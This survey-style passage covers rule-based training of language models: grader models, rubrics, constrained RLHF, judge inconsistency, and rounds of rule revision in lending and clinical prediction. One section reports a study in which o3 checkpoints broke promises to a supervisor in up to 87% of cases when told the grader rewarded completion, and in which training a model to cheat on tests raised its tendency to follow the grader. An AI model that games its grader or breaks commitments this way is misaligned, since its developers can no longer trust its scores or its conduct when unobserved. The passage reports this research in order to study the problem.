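Formal constraints are the easiest output to test, because a program can list every past rota that breaks "different nurses on Monday night and Tuesday morning", or produce a new rota that satisfies all the learned constraints and ask the manager what is wrong with it. They can be harder to read. The same sudoku rules take 27 lines when each line covers a whole row, column or block, and 810 lines when each covers two cells. Constraints inferred from behaviour need an extra check, because even a clearly written one, such as a ban on the kitchen, may be only one of several constraints that fit the records.

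With an implicit boundary like C-GLISp's, the user can check a setting by looking at the estimated probability that it is feasible and then trying it, but there is no rule to read or correct. The boundary also shifts after every trial, so an earlier check may no longer hold.

Anyone can read a rule written as a sentence and object to it, but two language models may apply it differently. For example, "prefer applicants with stable incomes" leaves unclear whether a seasonal worker with ten good years qualifies. The user has to check the decisions a particular model makes using the rule, and check them again when the model changes.

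## Written rules in the training of language models

A rule for a language model, such as "do not give personal investment advice", is easy to write but harder to use in training, because no formula can determine whether a paragraph contains investment advice. Developers therefore use a second language model, called a grader or judge, to check whether each answer follows the rule. The model in training may learn only from the grader's scores, without being given the rule.

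### From a sentence to a score

Designs differ, but most follow these steps:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the same question.
2. The grader judges each answer against each rule, for example with 1 for "followed", 0 for "broken" and ½ for "unsure".
3. A program combines these judgements into one score, often a weighted average.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

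In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, "high-scoring" means above the average for answers to the same question.

Suppose the bank trains an assistant for its customers with three rules, weighted 4, 3 and 3. A customer asks whether to move 20,000 in savings into a fund. One answer tells the customer to go ahead, and the other explains the risks at length without making a recommendation.

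| Answer | No personal investment advice (4) | Answer the question (3) | Be short and plain (3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, move it today" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Long explanation of the risks | 1 | ½ | 0 | 0.55 |

The first answer breaks the most important rule and still scores higher, so training makes such advice more likely. Any weight above 4.5 on the advice rule would reverse the order of these two answers. A weight above 6, the sum of the other two weights, would put every answer that follows the rule ahead of every answer that breaks it, provided the grader is never unsure about the advice rule. But if the bank added 50 more rules with a weight of 3 each, that threshold would rise to 156.

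A veto avoids this problem. Any answer that breaks the advice rule scores 0, whatever its other merits, so the long explanation scores higher, 0.55 to 0. But if every sampled answer contains advice, they all score 0 and that question gives GRPO no training signal.

A veto during training doesn't make the rule a hard constraint, because the finished model may still give advice when a question is unlike those in training. The bank would also have to check every answer before the customer sees it and withhold those that fail. Even then, if 5% of answers contain advice and the grader catches 90% of those, one answer in 200 would give a customer advice.

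### From constitutions to rubrics

In 2022 Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which used a list of 16 written principles to make a model less harmful. The model first criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and was then trained to produce the rewritten versions. Next, a language model compared pairs of answers, each time using one principle drawn at random, and its choices trained a reward model, which supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. The method did not weight the principles by importance.

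Also in 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind trained a chatbot called Sparrow with 23 rules. They had people try to make it break a particular rule and judge whether it had, then trained a grader on those judgements.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI made the rules more specific in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They broke the desired behaviour down into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "is judgemental towards the user". Which statements should be true depends on the type of request. A grader estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a linear formula combines the estimates into a score. The program fits the formula's weights to a small set of answers ranked from ideal to unacceptable. Training adds this score to the one from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness. The resulting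 model had an F1 score, which balances avoiding unsafe answers against avoiding needless refusals, of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

A constitution applies the same principles to every question, while a rubric is a checklist that can be specific to one question. For a question about chest pain, it might include "tells the user to call an ambulance if the pain spreads to the arm". *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses such checklists as the reward in reinforcement learning. Scale AI, the company behind the method, reports that the best version scored 0.319 on HealthBench-1k, a test of medical answers, compared with 0.249 for a model whose grader gave each answer an overall mark without a checklist. This is a relative gain of 28%, though the score remained low. Rubrics also worked at least as well as rewards based on reference answers written by experts.

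In the best version, the grader saw the whole checklist and gave one overall mark instead of adding up separate judgements, so the grader set how much each item counted. This takes one call to the grader per answer, but nobody can tell from a good mark whether the answer violated an important item.

In more recent work, Mehta, Panavas and Chen (2026, *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*) argue that experts should write the rubrics, because a program can check only narrow, superficial requirements, such as an answer's length. They apply expert-written rubrics to complicated instructions and to office tasks carried out by AI agents.

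Graders can also specialise: *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained to check medical answers for safety, compliance and ethics. In one of its examples, an answer recommends a statin for a patient whose LDL cholesterol is 195, but cites a guideline that excludes levels above 190. A statin may still be the right treatment, but the guideline doesn't cover this patient. The checker also labels an answer unsafe when it lacks the information to settle a serious concern. The largest version had an average F1 score of 87.4% on the developers' own tests, so even a specialised grader makes a fair number of mistakes.

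### Limits on average and limits for each answer

A weighted score lets good style make up for a violation. Constrained training takes the important rule out of the score and sets a limit on its violations. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this for language models in *Safe RLHF*. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict which answers people prefer.) They had people compare answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. One model learned a helpfulness score R from the first set of comparisons, and another learned a cost C from the second, with labels for which answers were harmful. The cost is above zero for harmful answers and below zero for harmless ones. Training then solves this problem:

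maximise the average of R subject to the average of C ≤ 0

A multiplier enforces the limit, as in the neural networks described earlier. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers to the researchers' test questions fell from 53% to 2.5%.

For the bank, R could be the average score on the two minor rules, and the limit could allow advice in at most 2% of answers. The first answer in the table then has an R of 1, and the second has an R of 0.25. Each answer that contains advice loses λ points, where λ is the multiplier. Training favors the second answer once λ is above 0.75, and λ keeps rising as long as more than 2% of answers contain advice.

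The limit in Safe RLHF applies only to the average cost. If nine answers have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 5, the average is −0.4 and the model meets the limit, because the nine very cautious answers offset the seriously harmful one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, applies the constraint to each question separately by counting only costs above zero. In this example, the average becomes 0.5, which breaks the limit.

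A limit for each question is also more sensitive to the cost model's mistakes than a limit on the average, where overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. If only costs above zero count, each false alarm adds to the violation and nothing offsets it, which may push the language model towards needless refusals.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) kept the average but added a statistical test before release, as in the Seldonian algorithms described earlier. They train the model toward a stricter limit than the test uses. The guarantee covers the cost model's scores, so the test misses harmful answers that the cost model scores as harmless.

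### Graders that miss violations in long rule sets

Checking every rule separately requires 912 grader calls per training question when there are 57 rules and 16 sampled answers. Giving the grader the whole rule set at once cuts this to 16 calls, but it also changes the verdicts.

In November 2026, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues compared the two procedures in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, used six language models to judge 500 conversations against 57 rules simplified from OpenAI's public guidelines for its models. If breaking any rule breaks the rule set, a judge's verdict on the whole set should match its most severe verdict on a single rule. The researchers call a judge inconsistent on a conversation when the two verdicts differ.

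Liao and colleagues describe a conversation in which a parent asks whether melatonin is safe for a 10-year-old. The AI replies that it generally is and suggests trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when given all 57 rules. In another case, the AI tells someone who feels "a bit buzzed" to take over from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as a violation when given only the rule against encouraging illicit behaviour, but with the full set it judged that the AI was encouraging safe behaviour.

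Inconsistency rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. When the judges had to give a verdict on every rule before the overall verdict, the overall verdict nearly always matched the others, so the rise was not simply a failure to combine their findings. The judges assessed individual rules differently when given the full set. For each judge, 65–79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate, which was almost always lower. Many of the largest drops were for style rules, such as "be concise and conversational", but all six judges also became more lenient about a safety-critical rule that forbids a model to pursue objectives other than those it was given.

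The rise in inconsistency with the number of rules may partly reflect accumulated errors. Suppose a judge wrongly reports a violation in 1% of separate checks. If the checks are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in about 2% of conversations with two rules, but in 44% with 57 rules. A perfect verdict on the whole set would then look inconsistent in nearly half of all conversations. A mismatch between "no" and "unsure" also counts as an inconsistency. Random errors can't explain why the violation rates for individual rules fell so consistently, but judges may be too strict when they see a rule alone, and there are no correct answers to check this against. Courts also interpret a law's provisions in light of one another. The concern for developers is that the judge decides which rules give way without anyone having approved it.

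Liao and colleagues tried three remedies. Requiring a verdict on each rule reduced inconsistency for three judges and increased it for two.

Further training worked better. Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges, received a reward when its verdict on the whole set of rules matched the most severe of its earlier verdicts on the individual rules. On held-out conversations, inconsistency fell from 71% to 38%. The training changed 36% of the verdicts on the whole set but only 4% of those on individual rules. It taught the judge to agree with its separate checks, so any mistakes in those checks remain. Training could equally have taught the judge to make its separate verdicts agree with its verdict on the whole set.

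The third remedy was to rewrite the rules without changing the judge. One program looked for conversations in which the rules were ambiguous, and another revised the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best revisions made the judge consistent on 18% and 21% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and inconsistent on 4% where it had been consistent. Both added explicit priorities and exemptions. For the bank, such a priority could be "the ban on investment advice applies even if the customer asks for a direct answer". Liao and colleagues say people should check all the revisions, since a clearer rule may no longer match what its author meant.

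The study did not test how inconsistent judges affect the models they train, but the bank's example shows the likely effect. If the grader misses the advice when given all the rules together, the veto is not applied and "Yes, move it today" gets full marks.

### Rubrics learned from expert writing

A grader can also apply every rule correctly and still reward bad work if the rules describe the wrong thing. Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta found this in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), when they asked language models to write missing sections of computer science papers at about the original length. Language models that compared these sections with the human originals preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. When the judges used a rubric written by GPT-5.6, the model's version scored higher every time.

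These first rubrics listed the claims and results that a section should mention. A model can satisfy such a list by summarizing the whole paper in the introduction. The human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Meta's method, published in September 2026, assumes that the expert's version should win and revises the rubrics until it does:

1. Collect passages by expert writers and have a model write competing versions.
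2. Have a language model write rubrics and score both versions.
3. Show another model the cases where the expert lost, and have it revise the instructions for writing rubrics.
4. Repeat, and keep the instructions that put the experts furthest ahead.

The methods described earlier extract principles from people's recorded choices. Here the researchers treat published expert writing as the preferred answer, so nobody has to compare answers.

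A first test used 13 papers, eight for revising the instructions and five for checking them. On those five, the human-written sections initially averaged 3.4 and the model's 7.6. After several revisions, the human-written sections averaged 5.0 and the model's 2.7. The new rubrics gave higher scores to sections that served their own purpose and left out material that belonged elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model, on two successive sets of rubrics and kept a third set for testing. GPT-5.6 graded the outputs on a scale where the human originals score 10. On the third set, the model rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. On the second set, however, the model scored 10.4 even before training, above the human originals, and GPT-5.6 scored 11.5. Rubrics developed to rank experts' writing first can fail to do so with a different writer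 or grader.

The human evaluation was small, with 38 comparisons. The researchers compared sections written for their own papers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2. For stories, the result was 19 to 1. Chance would rarely produce such lopsided results, but the judges had designed the method and knew what kind of writing it was meant to remove. They compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the results don't show that it writes as well as experts or the best other models. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), Jason Weston, one of the researchers, announced that they had "solved the AI slop problem", which is a stronger claim than these comparisons support.

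Results on the learned rubrics also varied by type of writing. The trained model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories, but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, where GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the grader used in training. In a separate comparison of graders, the weakest preferred model writing to expert writing for both stories and Wikipedia articles, even with the improved rubrics, which are of little use if the grader can't recognise when a text follows them.

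### Models that learn to please the grader

If the rules are right and the grader usually applies them correctly, a model can earn high scores either by following the rules as intended or by working out what the grader will reward. These two approaches look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to distinguish a model that cares about what its grader rewards from one that cares about what its developer's leadership wants. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI made two copies of the same model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.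 If a model cares only about what the leadership wants, the first copy should keep its promise more often than the second.

The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning for capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
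| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both versions sided with the grader, but the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise in nearly 87% of cases before it read any documents, so most of the change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. In coding tasks with harmless conflicts, such as whether to use double quotation marks, later versions also followed the grader more on average. Their responses to conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

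Teaching a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's supposed preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

None of these models learned from a rule set like the bank's, and the o3 versions lacked the safety training of a released model. But a developer who trains with written rules uses the same kind of process. If the bank's assistant learns to please its grader, it can exploit any gap in the grader's judgement, and good scores no longer show that it will follow the rules when nobody is grading it. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training cases may not help, because a model that predicts the grader correctly will score well on those too.

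New human feedback can limit some of the damage from over-optimisation, which is when higher scores from an automatic grader no longer mean better answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) train a model against a grader only until over-optimisation sets in, then collect new feedback from experts on a few answers, update the grader and continue. This corrects a misleading grader, but it doesn't show whether the model is following the experts' intentions or has learned to predict the new grader.

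### Detailed rules or broad values

Longer rule sets cover more situations but are harder to grade. OpenAI addressed this trade-off in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the guidelines from which Liao and colleagues had taken their 57 rules. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it dropped much of the detailed guidance on style and reorganised the guidelines around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version still has firm safety boundaries and a chain of command, which determines whose instructions apply when they conflict (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

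OpenAI's main argument for values is that models increasingly face situations that their instructions don't address. Suppose a customer tells the bank's assistant that a caller from "the fraud department" wants her to move her savings to a new account within the hour, and asks how to do it. A short, plain explanation of how to make the transfer gets full marks under all three rules, because it answers the question and contains no investment advice, but it also helps a thief. An assistant that understood why the bank has rules would warn her. The bank could add a rule about fraud afterwards, but there will always be another case nobody thought of.

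The case for detailed rules is that people can check whether a model follows them. The bank can count how many answers contain investment advice, set a limit of 2% and find out which rule a bad answer broke. Counting the answers that lacked care is much harder. One grader might consider the melatonin answer caring because it reassures a worried parent, while another might object that it doesn't suggest seeing a doctor. Rules also limit the influence of a developer's own moral views. OpenAI argued in an earlier explanation of its approach that it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level" if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society. The new version partly addresses this concern by making faithfulness to human intent the foundation.

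The writer Zvi Mowshowitz has criticised both approaches. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, he argued that relying only on rules seems bound to fail as models become more capable, and listed conflicts between rules of the same rank as one problem. He considers the 2026 version similar to the old one in practice. His main new objection, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for guidelines built on values, because a word like "care" gets much of its meaning from examples.

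There is little evidence yet on whether training on rules or on values produces better models. According to *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new guidelines and that it was exploring new ways to train them. Training on values also requires feedback, and if that feedback comes from a grader, a model can learn to produce whatever the grader scores highly, just as it can when trained on rules.

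The Princeton results support dropping minor rules, since judges were less consistent with longer lists. They also suggest keeping the few rules that must never be overridden and checking each one separately. With three such rules and 16 sampled answers, the bank would need 64 calls per question: 48 to check those rules and 16 to give each answer an overall mark for everything else. Checking all 57 rules separately would take 912.

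## Revising a rule set over several rounds

Few rule sets are right the first time. After lowering its age limit, the bank may find that it now approves people who recently defaulted, and it will want to fix this without undoing what already works. Some earlier methods also revised rules in cycles. The refining support vector machines moved thresholds inside the optimiser, RuleCleaner added exceptions to labelling rules, and Liao and colleagues had programs reword rules that judges applied inconsistently. This section is about whether a rule set gets better when a person or a language model sees each version and decides what to change next.

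### One round, step by step

Suppose the bank approves everyone who meets at least one of its rules and rejects everyone else. Staff have worked out the right decision under the new policy for 900 past applicants, and the bank divides these into three sets of 300. One round could go like this:

1. Score the rules on the first set. The age rule covers 60 applicants there, of whom 51 should be approved.
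2. Show the errors. Seven of the nine wrongly approved applicants defaulted in the past two years.
3. Propose an edit. A credit officer adds the condition "no default in the past two years".
4. Test the edit on the second set. It reverses 12 decisions, nine of them rightly and three wrongly.
5. Keep the edit or discard it, and record the reason.

Only the 12 reversed decisions matter in step 4, because the two versions agree on everyone else. If the edit were useless, so that each reversal was equally likely to be right or wrong, it would do at least this well about 7% of the time. That is fair evidence for a single edit. But if the bank tries ten unrelated useless edits of this kind, the chance that at least one does this well is about 53%.

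Once the bank has used the second set to choose which edits to keep, that set is no longer held-out data. The bank should use the third set only once, after the last round. If the result is disappointing and the bank revises the rules again, it needs new applicants for the next final test.

### Ripple-down rules

An edit can also break decisions that used to be right. Ripple-down rules, a technique from around 1990 for building expert systems, reduce this risk by adding each correction as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer, without changing any existing rule.

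The system described in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) stores each rule with the case that prompted it, called the cornerstone case. When an expert disagrees with an answer, the system shows the new case next to the cornerstone case of the rule that produced the answer. The expert then picks a difference between the two cases that justifies a different answer.

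Suppose the bank's age rule has Ana as its cornerstone case. She is 28, earns 60,000, has a master's degree and has never defaulted. Ben has a similar income and degree but defaulted last year, and Cara defaulted but has since repaid the debt. After two corrections, the rules look like this:

- if age > 26 and income > 50,000 and education = master's, then approve (Ana)
  - except if there was a default in the past two years, then reject (Ben)
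    - except if the applicant has repaid the debt in full, then approve (Cara)

Ana is still approved because the officer had to choose a condition that is true of Ben and false of Ana. The officer doesn't need to know the rest of the rule set. Two rules can't give an applicant conflicting answers, because each applicant follows a single path to one decision.

This protection covers only the cornerstone cases. Suppose the bank had rightly approved Dan, whose recorded default was a clerical error. Ben's exception would now reject him, and nobody would have compared the two cases. Rerunning all settled cases after each correction would catch this. Each exception also changes only the rule it is attached to, so a recent defaulter whom another rule approves still gets a loan until someone corrects that rule too.

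Bignold and colleagues used the technique to store advice for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In one task, the program had to get an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth, and in the other it steered a simulated car around obstacles. The advisers were also programs. Some recommended an action for one situation at a time, while others gave rules such as "if there is an obstacle on the left, turn right".

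An adviser with full knowledge of the valley task gave either 254 single recommendations on average or two rules, and the car learned about equally well either way. In the obstacle task, the figures were 232 and two. Bignold and colleagues did not measure how long people take to write a rule, but in the valley task, rules would take more time overall only if writing one took more than 127 times as long as giving a recommendation.

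Mistakes also do more harm when advice is stored. One simulated adviser was right 95% of the time, a rate taken from an earlier trial with people. A learner that always followed its stored advice did well for the first few attempts, but then the wrong recommendations accumulated until it got stuck in the valley. A second learner followed stored advice 80% of the time at first and less often with each attempt. It outperformed both the first learner and one without advice. Phasing out advice makes sense when experience can replace it, but a bank would want its lending policy to stay in force. And since no adviser had more than three rules, the experiment is weak evidence about how to maintain a tree after hundreds of corrections.

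### Editing rules that a program has learned

People can also start from rules that a program has learned. Yang, Kandogan and colleagues (2019) tested this at IBM in *HEIDL*. The task was to find sentences in purchasing contracts that concern communication between the parties, such as "Notices may be transmitted electronically". A neural network had learned 188 weighted rules from 28,174 sentences in IBM's own contracts. Four data scientists used these to build a short list of unweighted rules, where a sentence counts as communication if any rule matches it.

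For each rule, the screen showed up to four correct and four incorrect matches, along with its recall and its precision (the share of its matches that are correct). Users could add or drop a condition and see which sentences the rule gained or lost. They could also preview how approving a rule would affect the whole list, since a rule that looks good by itself may only match sentences that other rules already cover.

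Each participant worked for about 30 minutes and kept between five and eight rules. Yang and colleagues estimate that writing rules from scratch would have taken weeks. The test used 1,259 sentences that the participants had never seen, from 11 contracts of other companies. *A Study on Interaction in Human-In-The-Loop Machine Learning for Text Analytics* (2019), by the same researchers, calls the system RulesLearner and appears to describe the same experiment. It also includes two experts who wrote rules in the same interface without the learned rules.

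| Method | F1 score on other companies' contracts |
|---|---|
| All 188 weighted rules, unedited | 0.67 |
| Expert with over ten years' experience, from scratch | 0.56 |
| Best of the four participants | 0.55 |
| Neural network without rules | 0.44 |
| Top-scoring learned rules, chosen automatically | 0.41 |
| Average of the four participants | 0.32 |
| Expert comparable to the participants, from scratch | 0.22 |

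The average participant did worse than an automatic choice of the top rules, and only one of the four did better. When Yang and colleagues merged the participants' lists afterwards, the average score rose from 0.46 for pairs to 0.52 for groups of three and 0.55 for all four. It rose because larger groups were more likely to include the best participant. Every group with this person scored 0.55, because their list made the others redundant.

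The participants' edited lists were short enough to read, but each had an F1 score at least 0.12 lower than that of the 188 unedited rules.

One participant's rules scored 0.78 on the training sentences and 0.11 on the test set. The training score was always on the screen, and Yang and colleagues suspect that she chose rules mainly to raise it. She said she had not worked on this category before. Quick feedback on the same training sentences may have hurt her rules more than it helped.

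### Three or four rounds with clinicians

Clinical teams at the University of California, San Francisco, revised much more than the rules in their system, HACHI. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, June 2026) describes the system. A language-model agent reads clinical notes and proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, such as whether the patient lost consciousness. The answers go into a linear model with one weight per question.

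Within a round, the agent swaps questions in and out and keeps those that improve predictions on validation data. Between rounds, the team reviews the questions, the agent's answers for individual patients and the wrong predictions, and can then change the agent's instructions, the data or the way the program selects questions. Reviewing took one to two hours per round, or three to eight hours per task over three or four rounds. This apparently excludes the time for preparing data and changing code.

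The first task was to predict which children with a head injury have a traumatic brain injury, so that fewer children without one need a CT scan. The data covered 400 children with a traumatic brain injury and 400 without, from two hospital campuses. The team was an emergency paediatrician, a data analyst and three data scientists. The model had five questions. The scores are ROC-AUC values.

| Round | Change before this round | Score |
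|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.92 (0.88 on cleaned data) |
| 2 | Ask about the patient, not the note; remove children with an earlier diagnosis or scan result | 0.90 |
| 3 | Require each weight to have the sign that medical knowledge suggests | 0.90 |
| 4 | Count both campuses equally | 0.91 |

The score in round 1 was misleadingly high. One question asked about a brain bleed, which doctors normally discover only from the scan. The team found that many children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis, and that some notes mentioned scan results. Another question asked whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a standard test of consciousness, so the model was partly learning how staff write notes. The team's correction lowered the score from 0.92 to 0.90, so a program that keeps only the edits that raise the score would have rejected it.

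Before round 4, the team compared the campuses and found a score of 0.93 in Oakland but only 0.71 at Mission Bay, which supplied a quarter of the patients. Counting both equally raised the second figure to 0.86 and left the first unchanged. (The preprint from January gave 0.80 for Mission Bay, so the size of this gain is somewhat uncertain.)

Feng and colleagues compared HACHI's model with two baselines. The first was PECARN, the most widely used rule for this decision, which scored 0.75 when a language model extracted its criteria from the same notes. The second, a model built from risk factors that the medical search tool OpenEvidence had listed in one go, scored 0.85. With all three models set to catch at least 90% of the injuries, HACHI's cleared 81% of the uninjured children, the OpenEvidence model 64%, and PECARN 56%.

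The gain over round 1 is smaller. On the cleaned data, three rounds of feedback raised the score from 0.88 to 0.91. Each score would have a standard error of about 0.013 even if the test set had included all of the roughly 700 remaining children, so part of this gain could be due to chance.

The second task was to predict kidney injury after general surgery, using ten questions and the records of 1,600 patients. This time an anaesthesiologist supplied the clinical knowledge. The last column comes from a separate set of later patients.

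| Model | 2016 to March 2024 | April to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: default instructions | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Round 2: add the type of surgery, more specific questions and the clinician's suggestions | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Round 3: add precise definitions and medications | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal model, an existing risk score | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| OpenEvidence list of 30 factors | 0.70 | 0.67 |

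Round 2 brought nearly all the improvement. Round 3 seemed to add another 0.03 in ROC-AUC, but this gain disappeared in the later patients. The team could see each model's test results after every round, so the earlier patients were no longer held-out data by then. Round 3 may still have been worthwhile, because its main purpose was to define the questions precisely enough for different clinicians to answer them the same way, which ROC-AUC doesn't measure.

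The final kidney model also raises many false alarms. It cleared only 31% of the patients who stayed healthy when set to catch 92% of the injuries. The OpenEvidence list cleared 27% while catching 91%.

### Ten versions without a person

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Heuristic Learning*, left the revising to a language model. It writes a short Python program that classifies patients with if-then rules or a points score. The starting material is a statistical summary of the training data and the model's own medical knowledge, including suggested thresholds. The model then receives three things in each round:

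- a sample of the training patients whom the current version gets wrong
- a sample of those whom the previous version got right and the current one gets wrong
- all earlier versions, with the reasons for each change

It may make only small edits to thresholds, weights or conditions, and should first repair what the last edit broke. A new version doesn't have to be better than the last one. The program keeps every version that runs and at the end picks the one with the best results on validation data. The program uses the test data only after that choice.

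Xu and colleagues describe an example with a training set of 3,000 critical-care patients. Version 0 had a sensitivity of about 0.95 and a specificity of about 0.15, so it flagged about 95% of the patients with the outcome but also about 85% of those without it. The first few revisions mainly corrected this bias, and later ones made small trade-offs between the two kinds of error. The program selected version 9, which had the best balance. The performance curve therefore rises early and then flattens, as one would expect when the first version has one large fault that shows up in nearly every error.

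It is less clear whether the finished rules are good. The main tests used equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, so answering "yes" for everyone gives an F1 score of 0.667. Xu and colleagues compared seven language-model configurations on predicting depression from blood measurements, and the highest average F1 score was 0.664. The rules behind that score had a specificity of only 0.19. On the critical-care data, the best configuration reached an F1 score of 0.731.

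Xu and colleagues also tested whether old rules are a useful starting point when a hospital replaces one set of measurements with another. With 40 new training patients, revising the old rules gave an F1 score of 0.685, compared with 0.665 for starting from scratch. But accuracy was practically the same, at 0.589 and 0.591, and the revised rules differed mostly in giving more positive predictions.

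The description of the loop is slightly inconsistent. The method section states that the language model never receives validation results, but the account of the example attributes the revisions to "validation feedback". If the model did receive them, choosing the best version by its validation score would be less reliable, though the final test would still be sound.

### Corrections that become rules

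A correction to one answer is more valuable if it also improves later ones. Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models*, using a table of 159 records from cancer immunotherapy trials. Clinicians often ask for information that isn't in such a table, like which protein a drug targets. The system, FD-SCoPE, selects the relevant trials with a database query, then uses a short program to derive the missing value from the drug's name.

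When an expert corrects some values, a language model writes a program that reproduces the corrections. If there are at least six distinct values, the system sets aside 30% of them. The system accepts the program only if the program matches at least 90% of the values it was written from and 90% of those set aside. The program can then answer later questions of the same type.

In the test, the corrections for 299 questions came from an answer key, and no clinician took part. The system turned these corrections into 24 programs. On 1,201 other questions, the average F1 score rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. To check that the programs had not just memorised values, Roy Choudhury and colleagues repeated the test with corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on values from the other half rose from 84.1% to 90.5%.

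Most of the gains came from a few types of question. For dosing schedules, the F1 score rose from 21% to 93%. Of the 31 types, 10 improved by more than one point and 20 hardly changed.

The F1 score for the remaining type, 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs (which block the growth of blood vessels in tumours), fell from 100% to 5.9%, about what one correct answer in 17 would give. The system had reused a program it had learned for a neighbouring type of question. The acceptance check couldn't prevent this because it tests whether a program is right for its own type of question, not whether the system will also use it for other types.

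The failure is hard to see in the average because these 17 questions reduced the overall gain by only about 1.3 points, from 8.3 to 7.0. The researchers had assigned a fifth of each type of question to the feedback set, so about four of its 299 questions should have been anti-VEGF questions. Simply rerunning those after each new program would probably have revealed the failure, by showing correct answers turning wrong.

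Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert should approve every learned rule after seeing its validation record. In this case the record might have looked fine, so the expert would also need to see which other questions the program was about to answer. The study included only one pass of corrections, so it is unknown whether a second would have repaired the anti-VEGF answers or broken something else.

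### When another round helps

Another round of revision helps most when the errors show what caused them. In interviews for the RulesLearner study, researchers and developers who write text rules said that wrong matches are fairly easy to find and fix, but that thinking of other ways to phrase the same thing is much harder because they don't know what to look for. Consistent with this, the three better participants found only 13%, 25% and 39% of the communication sentences in the test contracts. The kidney team had a similar problem in round 1. No single wrong prediction shows that a model doesn't use the type of operation, so someone had to know that surgery matters.

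Rules are also easier to revise when changing one doesn't affect the others, as with the unordered rules in the Leiden pilot. In HACHI's linear models, however, every weight depends on the other questions and on the mix of patients. Over the four rounds, the weight for loss of consciousness rose from 2.70 to 3.46 and then 4.34, before falling to 1.58. In round 2, a normal coma-scale result in a child of two or older even raised the predicted risk, perhaps because it overlapped with other questions. A clinician therefore can't correct one weight in such a model without affecting the rest.

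More rounds can't resolve a disagreement about the right answer. If the bank's risk department rejects recent defaulters in one round and its sales department approves them in the next, the rules will keep switching back and forth. A list of newly broken cases, like the one in Medical Heuristic Learning, makes this easy to spot, because the same applicants keep reappearing. At that point the bank needs to decide its policy on them.

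Fresh test data are the easiest condition for a bank to meet, because new people apply every month. The bank can leave one version of its rules unchanged and test it on later applicants, much as the kidney models were tested on later patients. This takes time, especially for a rule that covers few people. At two covered applicants a month, collecting a hundred would take more than four years.

### Was it the person or the extra rounds?

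A rule set that improves over four rounds with an expert might have improved just as much without one. None of these studies fully separates the effect of the expert from the effect of the repeated rounds, though some of their comparisons help.

In their HACHI preprint, Feng and colleagues report that running the agent for more than ten iterations within a round did not significantly improve results on validation data. More searching under the same instructions had apparently stopped helping, so the later gains probably came from the changes between rounds. In the kidney task, for example, after the team told the agent to consider surgery, four of the ten questions in the next model were about the operation, and the score rose by 0.10.

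But the default instructions had limited the agent to patients' characteristics, so the team was partly removing a restriction that people had imposed. The OpenEvidence list, made without feedback, matched round 2 on the earlier patients but did much worse on the later ones. Feng and colleagues also had no group in which a language model gave the feedback between rounds, and no second clinical team working on the same data.

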